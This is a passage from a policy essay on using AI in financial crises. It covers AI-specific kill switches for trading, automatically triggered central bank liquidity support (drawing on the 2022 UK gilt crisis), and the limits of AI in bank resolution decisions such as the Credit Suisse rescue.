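In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, which she compared to circuit breakers and kill switches, that could restrict or halt all trading when defective AI models cause a crash. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, took the speech as a signal that AI needs its own financial regulation, and as a potential shift by the Bank of England, which had long maintained that existing rules were sufficient. Breeden was more tentative about market-wide guardrails, listing them among the ideas that the Bank's simulation work could explore, along with giving trading agents objectives that reflect public policy.

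Existing circuit breakers respond to any large enough price fall, including one that AI causes. A switch specifically for AI would still be useful because it could act before prices move, for example when a vendor discovers that last night's update to its model contains a serious error. It could also stop only the faulty systems and let everyone else continue to trade.

Halting or limiting a faulty model's trading requires knowing which orders come from it. MiFID II requires firms to mark orders generated by an algorithm, which would help, but the mark does not show which vendor's model made the decision. Authorities would need to have a register linking marked orders to vendors' models before the crisis began.

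They would also need to know how much of the buying and selling came from AI systems. Suppose that investors want to sell £100 million of a share in the next minute and others want to buy £70 million. If AI accounts for £60 million of the sales and £20 million of the purchases, switching it off leaves £40 million of sales and £50 million of purchases, and the price can recover. But if AI accounts for £60 million of the sales and £50 million of the purchases, switching it off leaves £40 million of sales and only £20 million of purchases. This makes the fall worse, because buy orders drop from 70p to 50p for every £1 of sell orders.

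The decision to halt trading might also come too late. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members discussed whether AI agents could shorten decision times so much that they challenge escalation (passing a problem up to someone with the authority to act) and controls such as kill switches and circuit breakers. The members come from banks, technology companies and universities, and their views are not official policy. If a trader needs one minute to notice a fault, the risk desk two minutes to confirm it and a senior manager five minutes to approve a shutdown, the firm would lose about $82 million in those eight minutes at Knight's average rate.

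This concern is more convincing for kill switches than for circuit breakers. An exchange's software can reject an order outside the price band however quickly an agent sends it. The slow part of a circuit breaker is the human response during the pause. Fifteen minutes may be enough for people to cancel orders and check for a fault, but probably not to find out why an AI model behaved as it did. A firm can shorten escalation by letting whoever first sees a fault stop the system without permission, and by promising not to punish reasonable false alarms.

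Some members of the Consortium asked whether AI creates new risks compared with ordinary algorithmic trading. Others answered that AI differs in scale and is less predictable. Unpredictability matters when deciding whether to restart a system. Knight's staff could in principle have found the old code, removed it and tested the result. But if an AI agent can respond differently to the same situation, a successful test is weaker evidence that it is safe to reconnect.

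A kill switch can also cause damage. Consortium members gave the example of a switch that turns off a faulty system but also blocks payments across the financial system. A firm could reduce this danger by giving the trading and payment functions separate permissions, so that staff can stop one without stopping the other. The damage from a market-wide switch would be harder to contain. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June warn that trouble could spread within minutes after an outage at a shared provider. Authorities would be causing such an outage deliberately if they switched off a model that many firms use.

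In June, members working on novel uses of AI proposed a sequence for dealing with failures: identify the type, detect how it shows up, establish the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and then apply controls that the firm has defined in advance. That sequence suits an error that spreads slowly. When a system is losing $10 million a minute, staff should contain the failure before diagnosing it, which Knight's staff did not do.

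### What a halt cannot do

A trading halt does not stop depositors from withdrawing their money. In the previous section's example, automated treasury systems withdrew £1 billion from a bank every five minutes, so the bank would lose another £3 billion during a 15-minute halt. News of the halt could persuade more depositors to leave. The bank also could not raise cash by selling shares until trading resumed, although it might still be able to sell bonds, most of which trade outside exchanges.

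A halt also doesn't reach every market. The US market-wide circuit breaker now stops trading in shares, share options and share-index futures together, which avoids the mismatch of 2010. It doesn't cover government bonds, currencies or exchanges in other countries. US government bonds are normally the easiest in the world to sell, but in March 2020 their market also came under severe strain, which a pause in share trading could not relieve. AI agents that trade in many markets could move their selling more quickly than people can to whichever market is still open.

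Halts are also costly for firms that trade to reduce their risks. Suppose a dealer has sold its customers insurance against a fall in the share market and loses £1 million for every 1% the market drops. It normally protects itself by selling futures as prices fall. If trading stops at −7% and reopens at −10%, the dealer loses £3 million that it could not hedge. Its AI system may therefore sell before the halt, which adds to the magnet effect, or sell something similar abroad.

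The dealer must still meet its other obligations while the exchange is closed. Its clearing house, which guarantees trades between firms, can demand collateral for losses from before the halt. The dealer then has to find cash within hours, even though it can't sell its shares and other firms may be keeping their cash in reserve.

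## Setting up liquidity support that starts automatically

When firms run short of cash in a crisis, a central bank can lend to them or buy the assets they cannot sell. In September 2022, the Bank of England took five days from the first warning to the first purchase of gilts (British government bonds). People made all the decisions, so the episode helps show which parts of a rescue an authority could prepare in advance.

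### From first warning to first purchase

Pension funds had put money into liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy long-term gilts so that the pension funds' assets rise and fall with the value of the pensions they owe. Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described the weakness in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee. In a simplified version of his example, a fund owns £100 million of gilts and owes £50 million. If the gilts lose 30% of their value, the fund's capital drops from £50 million to £20 million. The fund must then ask the pension funds for more money or sell gilts, and if many funds sell, the price falls further.

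On Friday 23 September the government announced unfunded tax cuts, and yields on long-term gilts rose by 0.3 percentage points. (A bond's yield rises when its price falls.) LDI managers first warned the Bank that day. On Monday 30-year yields rose by another 0.5 points. Managers' reports to the Bank implied extra sales of at least £50 billion, in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day. Yields fell on Tuesday morning, but by the evening they were 0.67 points above the morning's level. Managers now warned that several funds were about to owe more than they owned and would probably have to start winding up the next day.

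Bank staff designed the purchases overnight, in contact with the Treasury. On Wednesday morning the Bank's financial stability committee recommended action, its interest-rate committee received a briefing, and the Treasury agreed to cover any losses. The Bank announced the programme late that morning and began buying the same day. Thirty-year yields fell by more than a percentage point.

The Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of gilts a day for 13 trading days and later doubled the limit for the last five, so it could have spent £90 billion. It bought £19.3 billion, according to Bailey (2022) in *Measures to restore gilt market functioning*. This included £12.1 billion of conventional gilts and £7.2 billion of index-linked gilts, whose payments follow inflation. The Bank had sold them all by 12 January 2023. According to Hauser (2023), in *Looking through a glass onion*, the operation returned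 £3.8 billion to the government, though it could have made a loss if yields had kept rising for other reasons.

### What needed judgement and what only took time

The hardest step was finding out why yields were rising. Hauser, then head of markets at the Bank, says that the Bank's dashboard of yields, trading costs and market depth was "not enough to trigger action". Higher yields might have reflected only economic news. Only the funds and their trading partners could tell the Bank how much the funds would have to sell if yields rose further.

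Choosing the tool also took judgement. The Bank would have preferred to lend, but the LDI funds needed to reduce their debt. Many of the pension funds behind them had collateral but couldn't borrow quickly, and the banks already had plenty of cash and no good way to pass it on.

Other steps, such as preparing the auctions and briefing the committees, mostly took time. *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) explains that the Bank could start quickly because work on a purchase tool was already well advanced. The Bank had no such preparation for index-linked gilts. It heard of trouble in that market around 28 September but didn't start buying until 11 October. In a second letter, Cunliffe (2022) explains that officials did not yet know whether the funds could manage without this help, and that the Bank had to build the capacity first because it had never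 bought index-linked gilts.

The Treasury's promise to cover losses was a political decision about public money, but ministers could have made a similar promise in advance, up to a fixed amount. The main remaining obstacle to starting support automatically is therefore the diagnosis.

### Triggered facilities

Danielsson and Uthemann propose two versions of a triggered facility and expect authorities to need both. In the simple version, support starts when a market indicator crosses a threshold. In the other, the central bank's own AI system monitors for weaknesses, simulates several responses and carries out the best one, alone or with a human on the loop.

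Besides being fast, these facilities give firms less reason to run because, as in the earlier run model, firms expect prompt support. Knowing the trigger in advance also lets them work out how much they could lose. Suppose a fund can sell a bond today for £96. If it keeps the bond, it will have £100 if markets stay calm and £80 if others run. It would gain £4 or lose £16, so it should sell if it thinks the chance of a run is above 20%. If central bank support would keep the price from falling below £90, the fund could lose only £6, and it should keep the bond unless it thinks the chance of a run is above 40%.

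Danielsson and Uthemann apply this argument to AI. If AI systems predict that the central bank will step in after a certain fall in price, they won't settle on strategies that pay only if prices fall further. The argument is plausible, but it is not a result of their model of runs, which contains no central bank. It also depends on the private systems predicting that the support will arrive.

### Links between the authority's AI and the firms' AI

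Danielsson and Uthemann propose direct links between an authority's AI and firms' systems. The authority's AI could use these links to ask how the firms would respond to a possible rescue, as well as to a shock. It would then work out the combined effect of their answers and ask again. The firms would not have to hand over their underlying data.

In a hypothetical case, the authority asks ten firms what they would sell if gilt prices fell by 5%. They answer £8 billion, which the authority expects to push prices down by another 2%. It asks again about a 7% fall, and the answer rises to £12 billion, enough for a total fall of 8%. If the answers keep growing at this rate, further rounds bring the total to a 9% fall and £16 billion of sales. The Bank of England ran a similar exercise in 2024 with only two rounds, which in this case would have stopped at 8%. The authority could then repeat the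 questions with different loan offers and compare how much each one reduces the selling.

The gilt crisis suggests that such answers will be rough. LDI managers often revised their estimates of how much they would sell, partly because they were waiting to hear how much money their pension fund investors would provide. Even with a faster link to a manager's AI system, the authority can't learn what the pension funds will provide before they decide. Firms could also exaggerate their planned sales to get more support, so the authority could test their honesty by comparing their past answers with what they did. An unusual question could reveal what the authority is worried about, but the authority could hide its concerns by sending many routine questions every day.

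People would still decide what the authority's system should protect, which responses it may choose from and how much it may spend. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that several authorities could train this system together through federated learning, in which each trains the model on its own data and shares only the resulting settings. The central bank would still have few crises to test it on. A fixed threshold is cruder, but officials can check in advance when support would start, which is a good reason to begin with one.

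### Designing the trigger

The table compares the Bank's purchases with an invented facility that starts by itself.

| Choice | Bank of England purchases, 2022 | Invented triggered loans |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Market data and conversations with firms | Rise in 30-year yields over two trading days |
| Threshold | None set in advance | 0.8 percentage points |
| Size | Up to £5 billion a day, later £10 billion | £5 billion, then a person must approve more |
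| Price | Undisclosed limit relative to the market price | 2 percentage points above the central bank's main rate |
| Collateral | None, because the Bank bought the gilts | Gilts at a 15% haircut |
| Expiry | 13 trading days | 5 trading days unless a committee extends it |
| Power to suspend | Bank reviewed the terms daily | Two named officials, one always on duty |

This threshold would have started the loans on Monday 26 September, well over a day before the Bank acted, but it benefits from hindsight. A threshold of 0.3 points, just above the largest daily rise since 2000, would have started them on Friday, when nobody knew how much of the rise came from forced selling. The choice of indicator matters as much as the threshold. The gap between buying and selling yields on 30-year gilts, a common measure of market stress, rose from about 0.5 to 2.5 hundredths of a percentage point, but the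 higher figure is from 11 October, almost two weeks after the purchases began. A trigger set at that level might have started the loans far too late.

Starting the loans on Monday would not have solved the main problem, because the LDI funds couldn't use more debt. An automatic facility saves time only if its designers chose a tool that suits the crisis that occurs.

Setting the haircut on collateral involves a similar guess. At a 15% haircut, a fund can borrow £85 million against £100 million of gilts. If the gilts lose 30%, as in Cunliffe's example, and the fund fails before it can provide more collateral, the central bank loses £15 million. A 30% haircut would have covered the loss, but the fund would have received only £70 million.

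Software also needs a reliable price. In October 2022 screens sometimes showed much better prices for index-linked gilts than large sellers could get, so investors sold to the Bank at its lower prices. The Bank responded by refusing to pay more than the closing prices of 10 October. Alexander and colleagues say this limit was workable partly because it applied for only four days. An automatic facility would need a similar fallback, or an instruction to call a person when prices differ between screens.

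A firm end date puts pressure on borrowers to repair their finances. LDI funds sold more to the Bank after the governor repeated on 11 October that it would stop buying on the 14th. An end date also limits side effects. Bank Underground's *Stable gilts and stable prices* (2024) estimates that if the Bank held such purchases for very long, it would have to raise interest rates by 0.2–0.4 percentage points to offset the effect on inflation. The support should therefore also end automatically unless people decide to extend it.

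The power to suspend the facility protects the central bank from a faulty trigger, but it makes the promise of support less credible. In the earlier example, the fund keeps its bond if the chance of a run is below 40%. If the fund thinks there is a 30% chance that officials will suspend the support during a run, its expected loss in a run rises from £6 to £9, and the 40% limit drops to about 31%. The central bank can reduce this effect by publishing narrow grounds for suspension, such as faulty data or a cyberattack.

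### Two false starts for each crisis day

If one day in 1,000 is a crisis day and the trigger fires wrongly on 0.2% of calm days, it will fire wrongly about twice for every crisis day. Even if it never misses a crisis, only about a third of its activations will be correct.

The ratio looks worse when we count crises instead of days. Over 43 years, the same rates give about 16 crisis days and 31 false starts. If all 16 days belong to one crisis, the facility starts once and stays open, so there are 31 false starts for one real start. The number of false starts might be lower, because false alarms also tend to cluster in turbulent weeks.

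Whether this is acceptable depends on how much a false start costs. If starting on time in the real crisis saves £5 billion, the facility is worthwhile as long as each false start costs less than about £160 million. Loans at a penalty rate should usually cost less than that, because firms that don't need the money have little reason to borrow. Automatic purchases are riskier, because a central bank that buys £5 billion of bonds by mistake loses £200 million if their price then falls by 4%, although it could also gain.

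A false start could do more damage if it frightened people. In MNI's *BOE Urges Signups For Non-Bank Gilt Facility*, Vicky Saporta, the Bank of England's executive director for markets, rejects the idea that activating emergency lending could cause instability. She points out that markets welcomed a similar step during the pandemic, when they were clearly in trouble. That precedent is less reassuring for a false start, because investors who see emergency lending on a calm day may wonder whether the central bank knows of a problem they don't.

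Giving an official ten minutes to veto the start would cut the 31 false starts to about six if she stopped four out of five. The loans should begin if she does not respond, because in a real crisis she may be busy with something else. Ten minutes is enough to spot a broken data feed or a budget announcement, but probably not to repeat the diagnosis that took the Bank several days.

### Objections

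Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. The high price of emergency loans is unlikely to prevent it by itself. Keeping an extra £1 billion in cash might cost a bank 1% a year, or £40 million over four years. Borrowing the same amount once in that time, for ten days at 2 percentage points above the normal rate, would cost only about £550,000 extra. A bank that is sure of the loan will hold less cash, so the central bank should lend only to firms that already meet a minimum standard for their own liquidity.

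Discretion doesn't remove moral hazard either, because firms that have seen one rescue expect another. Hauser warns against repeatedly providing public insurance in a crisis and tightening the rules only afterwards. With a triggered facility, an authority would at least have to set the conditions before anyone needed the money.

Traders might also try to set off a known trigger. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research on the magnet effect of circuit breakers, an example of how a known threshold can change the way people trade. With liquidity support, traders could buy gilts cheaply, push the market over the threshold with a burst of sales elsewhere and profit from the recovery. Using average prices over a day would make this more expensive. The Bank kept its price limits secret in 2022 partly to prevent gaming, but a completely secret trigger would not reassure anyone. One compromise is to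 publish the point at which support is certain to start and keep the right to start it earlier.

That compromise would also preserve some constructive ambiguity, the practice of leaving firms unsure whether the central bank will rescue them so that they stay careful. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that this uncertainty also prevents AI systems from learning how authorities will react. Hauser sees some merit in replacing the "crude guesswork" that ambiguity can produce, but he doubts the lasting value of facilities whose terms are too vague to influence firms or too specific to adapt to events. Ambiguity is most useful in calm years, when it encourages firms to hold cash, and most dangerous once they are deciding whether to run. A published minimum level of support with strict entry conditions keeps much of the benefit of ambiguity.

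The legal objection is harder to answer for purchases than for loans. In 2022 the Bank's executive acted under its statutory duty to protect financial stability, but the Treasury guaranteed the purchases and raised the limit on the Bank's bond portfolio by £100 billion. A permanent guarantee of that size would commit future ministers to a risk they had not examined. The Bank also launched a temporary lending facility that October, and Bailey judged that the Bank's own capital could support it without a Treasury guarantee if demand was not too high. A capped lending facility could therefore probably start without a minister's approval on the day, if its terms stayed within the Bank's existing powers. Parliament should still be able to question the officials who set the trigger.

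### Facilities that already exist

The table lists lending facilities that the Bank of England has used or prepared since 2022. A "repo" is in effect a loan secured by bonds.

| Facility | Borrowers | What starts the lending |
|---|---|---|
| Indexed Long-Term Repo | Banks | A weekly auction, on Tuesdays |
| Short-Term Repo | Banks | A weekly operation, on Thursdays |
| Discount Window Facility | Banks | A bank's request |
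| Temporary Expanded Collateral Repo Facility | Banks, to help their clients | A Bank of England decision in October 2022; it closed in November |
| Contingent Non-Bank Financial Institution Repo Facility | Insurers, pension funds and LDI funds | A Bank of England decision |

None of them starts when a market indicator crosses a threshold. The first three are always available, so they can't start by mistake, and a sound bank with good collateral can rely on them. For simple loans to banks, keeping a facility permanently open may therefore be better than designing a trigger. But it would have to be open when a bank needs it, because an auction on Tuesday doesn't help a bank whose depositors withdraw their money on Wednesday.

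The facility for non-banks comes closest to filling the gap the gilt crisis exposed. The Bank opened it for applications in January 2025, so firms can complete the contracts before they need money. The Bank still decides whether to activate it, and Saporta says its executive will decide when the gilt market is in severe trouble. The Bank of England's *Contingent Non-Bank Financial Institution Repo Facility (CNRF)* adds that the Bank will set the price and other terms on activation, to suit the market.

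To make this facility automatic, the Bank would have to give up some of that flexibility. It could publish default terms for the first £5 billion, let a trigger release that amount, and leave the executive to decide on the rest. Danielsson, in *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, suggests releasing money before private AI systems start a run, and this first instalment could arrive in time. It would not help funds that need to reduce their debts, as the LDI funds did. Saporta does not rule out more temporary purchases, for which the Bank would still need people to decide what to buy and at what price.

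## Deciding how to resolve a failing bank

Emergency lending can keep a solvent bank open while it looks for cash. A bank that has lost most of its capital needs a buyer, new capital or an orderly closure, and the authorities often have only a weekend to choose. By Monday, another bank may own the branches and investors may have lost billions, so the authorities can't easily undo the choice.

### The steps, and what AI could do at each

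The table lists the steps of a resolution in order, from the first judgement to the public announcement, although they overlap in practice. The division of work is inferred from the six questions about assigning tasks to AI and is not an official standard.

| Step | AI could prepare | AI could recommend | A named person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging that the bank is failing | Hourly forecasts of its cash and capital | When to intervene | Whether the bank is failing and has no private rescuer |
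| Public-interest test | A map of the firms and households that depend on the bank | Whether insolvency looks manageable | Whether the harm from insolvency justifies resolution |
| Valuation | Loan-by-loan estimates under several assumptions | A range of losses | Which assumptions to adopt |
| Choice of tool | The cost of each tool to each group of creditors | A ranking of the tools | Which tool to use, and so who bears the losses |
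| Approval | A draft decision with its evidence | Points that need a better explanation | Whether to sign |
| Announcement | Drafts for customers, staff and markets | Wording and timing | What to promise, and when |

After the run, the invented bank from the opening section has no cash, £17 billion in bonds valued at the distressed price and £60 billion in loans. It owes £67 billion to depositors and £8 billion to investors who hold bonds designed to absorb losses. It is Friday evening, and depositors will probably try to withdraw another £5 billion on Monday.

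An AI system could forecast those withdrawals from payment data and update the forecast all weekend. Officials still have to judge whether the bank is failing, partly because a leaked finding of failure can bring the bank down by driving out the remaining depositors, even if the forecast was wrong. Officials also have to find out whether another bank or a large shareholder would put in money, and the answer may depend on a phone call that isn't recorded in any dataset.

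The public-interest test then determines whether the bank goes into resolution or ordinary insolvency. AI could work out that 40,000 companies pay wages from accounts at the bank and that 9,000 of them have no account elsewhere. An official has to decide whether a missed payday at those 9,000 companies is serious enough to justify resolution, and defend that decision. Staff can do much of the groundwork in calm times. The SRB's work programme (2025) describes dashboards that support the test. SRB teams update the test mainly for new banks and for banks that meet certain risk and legal criteria, and revise it if a bank gets into trouble.

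Valuation matters most for the later steps, and the SRB describes it as the basis for an authority's resolution decisions. Regulation Tomorrow's *SRB issues expectations on valuation capabilities* (2025) explains that the euro area's standard is a "fair, prudent and realistic valuation". Banks need information systems that can supply up-to-date data for it. For the invented bank, the valuation depends mainly on the loans. The table assumes that the authority wants the bank to reopen with £4 billion of capital.

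| Loss on the loans | Assets | Shortfall against debts of £75 billion | Debt to write off or turn into shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | £74.6 billion | £0.4 billion | £4.4 billion |
| 10% | £71 billion | £4 billion | £8 billion |
| 15% | £68 billion | £7 billion | £11 billion |

Bondholders can cover a 10% loss in full. If the loss is 15%, their bonds fall £3 billion short, and the authority has to take the rest from deposits above the insured limit or find it elsewhere.

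AI could help most by reading the loan files. Thirty analysts, each working 20 hours over the weekend at half an hour per file, would read 1,200 files, while an AI system might read all 200,000. But the difference between a 10% and a 15% loss estimate may come from a single assumption, such as how far house prices will fall, which reading more files will not settle. A prudent valuer might choose 15% and a realistic one 10%. A named person should make that choice because it moves £3 billion of losses from one group to another.

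The files may also be incomplete. MLex's *Banks face further work on valuation, crisis transfers, EU resolution body says* (2026) reports that in July the SRB still found gaps in EU banks' valuation work and in their ability to separate or transfer businesses during a crisis. AI would quickly produce unreliable figures from poor data.

Valuers also estimate what creditors would have received in an ordinary insolvency, because creditors can usually claim compensation if resolution leaves them worse off. That insolvency never takes place, so nobody can check the estimate against an actual outcome. An AI system therefore can't learn from errors in these estimates as it can from errors in predicting loan defaults.

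Once it has a valuation, the authority chooses a tool. Agence Europe's *SRB guidelines to help European banks demonstrate their ability* (2026) lists a sale to another firm, a transfer to a bridge bank and a transfer of assets to a separate company. A bridge bank keeps vital services running until the authority finds a buyer. The separate company usually takes bad assets and sells them slowly. In a "bail-in", the authority writes off some of the bank's debts and turns others into shares, and the bank stays open.

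AI could calculate what each resolution tool would cost each group of creditors. Ranking the tools is harder, because some of the harms don't appear in the figures available over the resolution weekend. A sale to the largest competitor may be the cheapest option for depositors but leave the country with one dominant bank. Hirt (2026) notes in *Finanzmarktaufsicht* that UBS is now the only big bank in Switzerland. A tool that spares creditors from losses also adds to moral hazard.

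In the euro area, the Single Resolution Board (SRB) can't approve its own plan. The European Commission and the Council, which represents the member governments, have 24 hours to object. An AI system could assemble the evidence for them and point out gaps in the reasoning. The Commission and the Council should also see the options that the SRB rejected.

The authority has to tell depositors in its announcement whether they can use their money on Monday. AI could draft the announcement in ten languages and check the versions for contradictions. An official should decide what to promise, because the authority has to keep the promise and its critics may later quote the announcement in court.

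### What resolution authorities use now

It is unclear whether any resolution authority uses AI for these decisions. The SRB planned to update several software tools in 2026, including a valuation tool, a crisis liquidity monitor and a bail-in calculator, but its list of updates does not mention AI. The SRB is also investing in software that drafts its annual decisions on how much loss-absorbing debt banks must hold. Its Innovation Laboratory, which opened in 2025, tests ideas such as automated workflows and scenario modelling, some of which may involve AI.

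None of this is a documented use of AI in a resolution, and the SRB's plans don't show what authorities in Britain or the United States do. Some of the work may not need AI. Once officials have settled the valuation and the legal ranking of creditors, ordinary software can calculate each creditor's loss, and a court can check the result.

### A small bank and Credit Suisse

The case for relying on AI is strongest when the bank is small. Suppose a local bank fails and the rule is to accept the bid that costs the deposit insurer least. One bidder will take all the deposits and loans if the insurer pays it £30 million. A second bidder asks for £50 million but leaves the insurer with loans that should bring in £25 million, so the insurer's net cost is £25 million. An AI system can estimate the value of those loans and recommend the second bid.

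Staff can check the largest loans in an afternoon, and one authority can make most of the decision. If the loans bring in only £15 million, the insurer will have chosen the wrong bid and lost an extra £5 million. An official should still sign off on the decision because it closes a bank, but she can reasonably rely on the recommendation.

The rescue of Credit Suisse in March 2023 had no clear objective and no single decision-maker. *Wie das CS-Debakel juristisch bewertet wird* (2026), a guest article in Bilanz by the lawyer Daniel Daeniker, describes how the run intensified. On Wednesday 15 March, a journalist asked the chairman of the bank's largest shareholder whether he would invest more, and he answered "absolutely not". Customers then withdrew more than 10 billion Swiss francs a day for three working days.

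cash's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader* describes the authorities' response. On the same Wednesday, the supervisor FINMA and the Swiss National Bank said that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements, and the central bank announced it would provide liquidity. On Thursday the Federal Council, the Swiss government, issued an emergency ordinance on liquidity support. On Sunday 19 March the authorities announced that UBS would take over Credit Suisse, and the Federal Council amended the ordinance. By the end of the month Credit Suisse had drawn 168 billion francs, which it later repaid in full.

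The rescue was a state-supported merger, not a formal resolution. According to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*, the package included a guarantee against 9 billion francs of losses and a public liquidity backstop of up to 100 billion. Credit Suisse's shareholders received 3 billion francs. FINMA also ordered the bank to write off its Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which banks issue to absorb losses in a crisis. Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* puts their nominal value at about 16 billion francs.

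An AI system that monitored only the regulatory ratios would have judged the bank sound on Wednesday, as its supervisors publicly did. An AI system's advice on the write-down would have depended on its instructions. Shareholders normally lose their money before bondholders do, so a system instructed to protect that order would have advised against the write-down. Bondholders would have recovered about 19% of their claims if they had received the 3 billion francs that went to shareholders. A system instructed to limit the need for public money might have recommended the write-down, because cancelling a bank's debt increases its capital. Each recommendation would have been right for its objective, and the authorities had to choose the objective that weekend.

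### What the courts have decided so far

The write-down is still in dispute. In a partial decision on 1 October 2025, the Federal Administrative Court annulled FINMA's order because it lacked a sufficient legal basis. About 3,600 investors had complained, according to SRF's *Credit-Suisse-Notübernahme*. FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, which suspended the effect of the ruling, so the bonds remain worthless for now. The appeal was still pending on 22 October 2026, when Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) discussed it. The lower court has paused the related cases until the Supreme Court decides.

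Lawyers disagree about the ruling. *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* (Khosa, 2026) emphasises the court's doubts that the conditions for a complete write-down were met. Khosa's law firm organises investors' claims, so it has an interest in that reading. *Notrecht und Rechtsstaat* (Chervet and Schank, 2026) reports that many articles in Swiss legal journals criticise the court for interpreting the law too formalistically.

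Bondholders have had less success in the United States. In July 2026 an appeals court rejected a claim for about $370 million, ruling that Switzerland had immunity because it had acted as a regulator, not a market participant. Japanese investors have begun an arbitration case against Switzerland under an investment treaty.

FINMA's legal basis also came up in a dispute over bonuses linked to the AT1 bonds. Two former managers argued that FINMA could not order the write-down because Credit Suisse met its minimum capital requirements, as FINMA had announced that Wednesday. Their argument shows that a statement meant to calm depositors can be used in a lawsuit three years later. Arbitrators rejected it, and a New York court confirmed their decision, according to AWP's *UBS gewinnt laut Bloomberg US-Rechtsstreit um Boni für CS-Manager* (2026).

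The Federal Supreme Court has upheld other parts of the rescue. In October 2025 it dismissed a former shareholder's claim for damages. In its written reasons, published in September 2026, the court accepted that the situation in March 2023 justified emergency law. According to a commentary in Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026), the judgment gives the government broad emergency powers, though with a reservation.

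In September 2026 the Supreme Court also upheld the government's cuts to the bonuses of senior Credit Suisse staff. The banking law allows measures on pay "for the duration" of state support. The Federal Administrative Court had taken this to mean that the government could only postpone the bonuses. The Supreme Court ruled that the phrase limits when the government may order a measure, not how long the measure lasts, so the government could cancel the bonuses.

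Two courts read the same clause differently, and it took three and a half years to get an answer. In March 2023, an AI legal adviser could have defended either reading. Ministers would have needed to know that both were possible, because a system that gave them only the more probable reading would have hidden a risk they were taking.

### Do such decisions need elected leaders?

In his VoxEU article, Danielsson argues that letting AI decide how to resolve crises would be neither democratically acceptable nor prudent. He considers it democratically unacceptable because resolving a severe crisis may involve changing the law and redistributing wealth, which only political leaders have the legitimacy to do.

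His example of a change in the law is an emergency session of parliament during the Credit Suisse rescue. But the Federal Council, not parliament, issued the ordinance on Thursday and amended it on Sunday. Parliament elects the Federal Council's seven members, so the decision still had a democratic basis, but a narrower one than a vote in parliament would have given it.

Most resolutions need no new law, because legislators created resolution regimes so that authorities could impose losses without improvising. AWP's *Finma genehmigt Stabilisierungsplan der UBS* (2026) reports that in November 2026 FINMA judged that a bail-in could restore UBS under its current plan, although this would also require extensive public liquidity support. FINMA supports a government proposal, then still in consultation, to add further legal options, such as ordering the sale of a whole bank, so that it can avoid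 emergency law. The premise about changing the law therefore applies mainly to crises that legislators have failed to prepare for, and better laws could make those rarer.

Redistribution is harder to avoid, because the authority may have to choose between defensible estimates of a bank's losses. In the invented case, 10% and 15% are both defensible, and choosing the higher figure costs depositors £3 billion. If everyone knew what the bank was worth, a defender of automation could argue that the money is already lost and the law sets the order of losses, so the authority only calculates each party's share. Even the usual order did not hold at Credit Suisse, where shareholders received 3 billion francs and AT1 bondholders received nothing.

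The premise that only political leaders may make these decisions is the weakest, because unelected experts already make them. FINMA's order cancelled 16 billion francs of debt. Central banks decide which banks receive emergency loans, and resolution authorities decide which creditors take losses. Parliaments delegate these powers to people who can act quickly and understand banks. If a parliament can delegate such a decision to FINMA, it could in principle delegate it to an AI system.

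But delegation has limits. A law defines what the authority may do, the authority has to give reasons, a government or parliament can replace its leaders, and a court can annul its decisions. The AT1 case is about whether FINMA stayed within its limits. EU legislators were also cautious about delegating to the SRB, and gave the Commission and the Council a part in its decisions.

A parliament could delegate a task to software if it could describe the task precisely enough. It can specify how creditors rank, and a bail-in calculator can apply that ranking. But it can't specify in advance how to weigh the interests of foreign bondholders against competition between banks in a rescue nobody has foreseen, so it has to leave that choice to someone it can question afterwards.

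The argument is therefore more convincing if it requires a person with delegated authority to decide only where the law leaves open who will bear a loss. A minister need not approve every valuation, but an unelected official's authority to make this choice doesn't entitle her to delegate it to a machine.

Danielsson's other objection, on grounds of prudence, is that in the worst crises the practical objectives emerge only as authorities, courts, private firms and politicians negotiate, and that much of the important information is never written down. This fits the Credit Suisse weekend fairly well, since the authorities could not know what terms UBS would accept until they talked to it.

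However, the participants in a negotiation who have the best information may use it for their own benefit. A buyer, for example, wants a low price and a large guarantee. An AI system that independently estimated the value of the bank's businesses could strengthen the authorities' position, even if it took no part in the decision. The prudential objection supports keeping people in charge of the talks, but it is a weak argument against giving them this estimate.

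### What it takes to hold someone responsible

A minister's signature makes a resolution decision formally legitimate even if she does not understand it. But to hold someone responsible for the decision, the public needs a record of the reasons, a person who can answer questions about them, and a decision that a court can review. An AI valuation that nobody can explain would weaken all three safeguards.

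Suppose the authority accepts a 15% loss on the hypothetical bank's loans because its AI system produced that figure. It then writes off or converts all £8 billion of the bonds and takes £3 billion from large depositors. A useful record would include the assumptions behind the estimate, such as a 25% fall in house prices, and officials' reasons for rejecting milder ones. If nobody can explain the estimate, officials can record only that the system produced it. The depositors then have nothing specific to dispute, and the authority cannot show them that it treated them fairly.

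A parliamentary committee might call the official who signed and ask why she did not choose 10%. If she can't say what evidence would have changed her mind, she is responsible only in name. Like private firms, officials could be tempted to blame the AI. A law could rule out that excuse by making whoever signs answerable for the valuation. Officials would then have a good reason to demand a valuation they can follow.

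A court can rarely reverse a bank rescue and may only be able to award compensation. To award it, the court has to establish what the bank was worth and whether the authority's judgement was reasonable at the time.

The Zurich Commercial Court faces a related problem in the claim that UBS paid Credit Suisse's shareholders too little. It has commissioned an expert valuation of Credit Suisse as it stood before the merger. Daeniker argues that the result should be only one of many considerations, because it is unclear how to value a bank that may be about to close.

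A court could commission a similar valuation of the invented bank. If the expert estimated the loss at 11% and the AI system had estimated it at 15%, the court would still not know whether the system was wrong or had correctly allowed for the danger of forced sales that weekend. The authority should keep the model version and the data, as with routine supervisory orders, so that the court can at least repeat the estimate.

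Human valuations can have the same faults. An experienced valuer may choose 15% largely by instinct and invent reasons afterwards, and a team that works through the night may leave poor notes. An AI system can save every input, so its record could be more complete than the team's. But the system's explanation of its own estimate is weak evidence, because it may not describe how the system arrived at the number.

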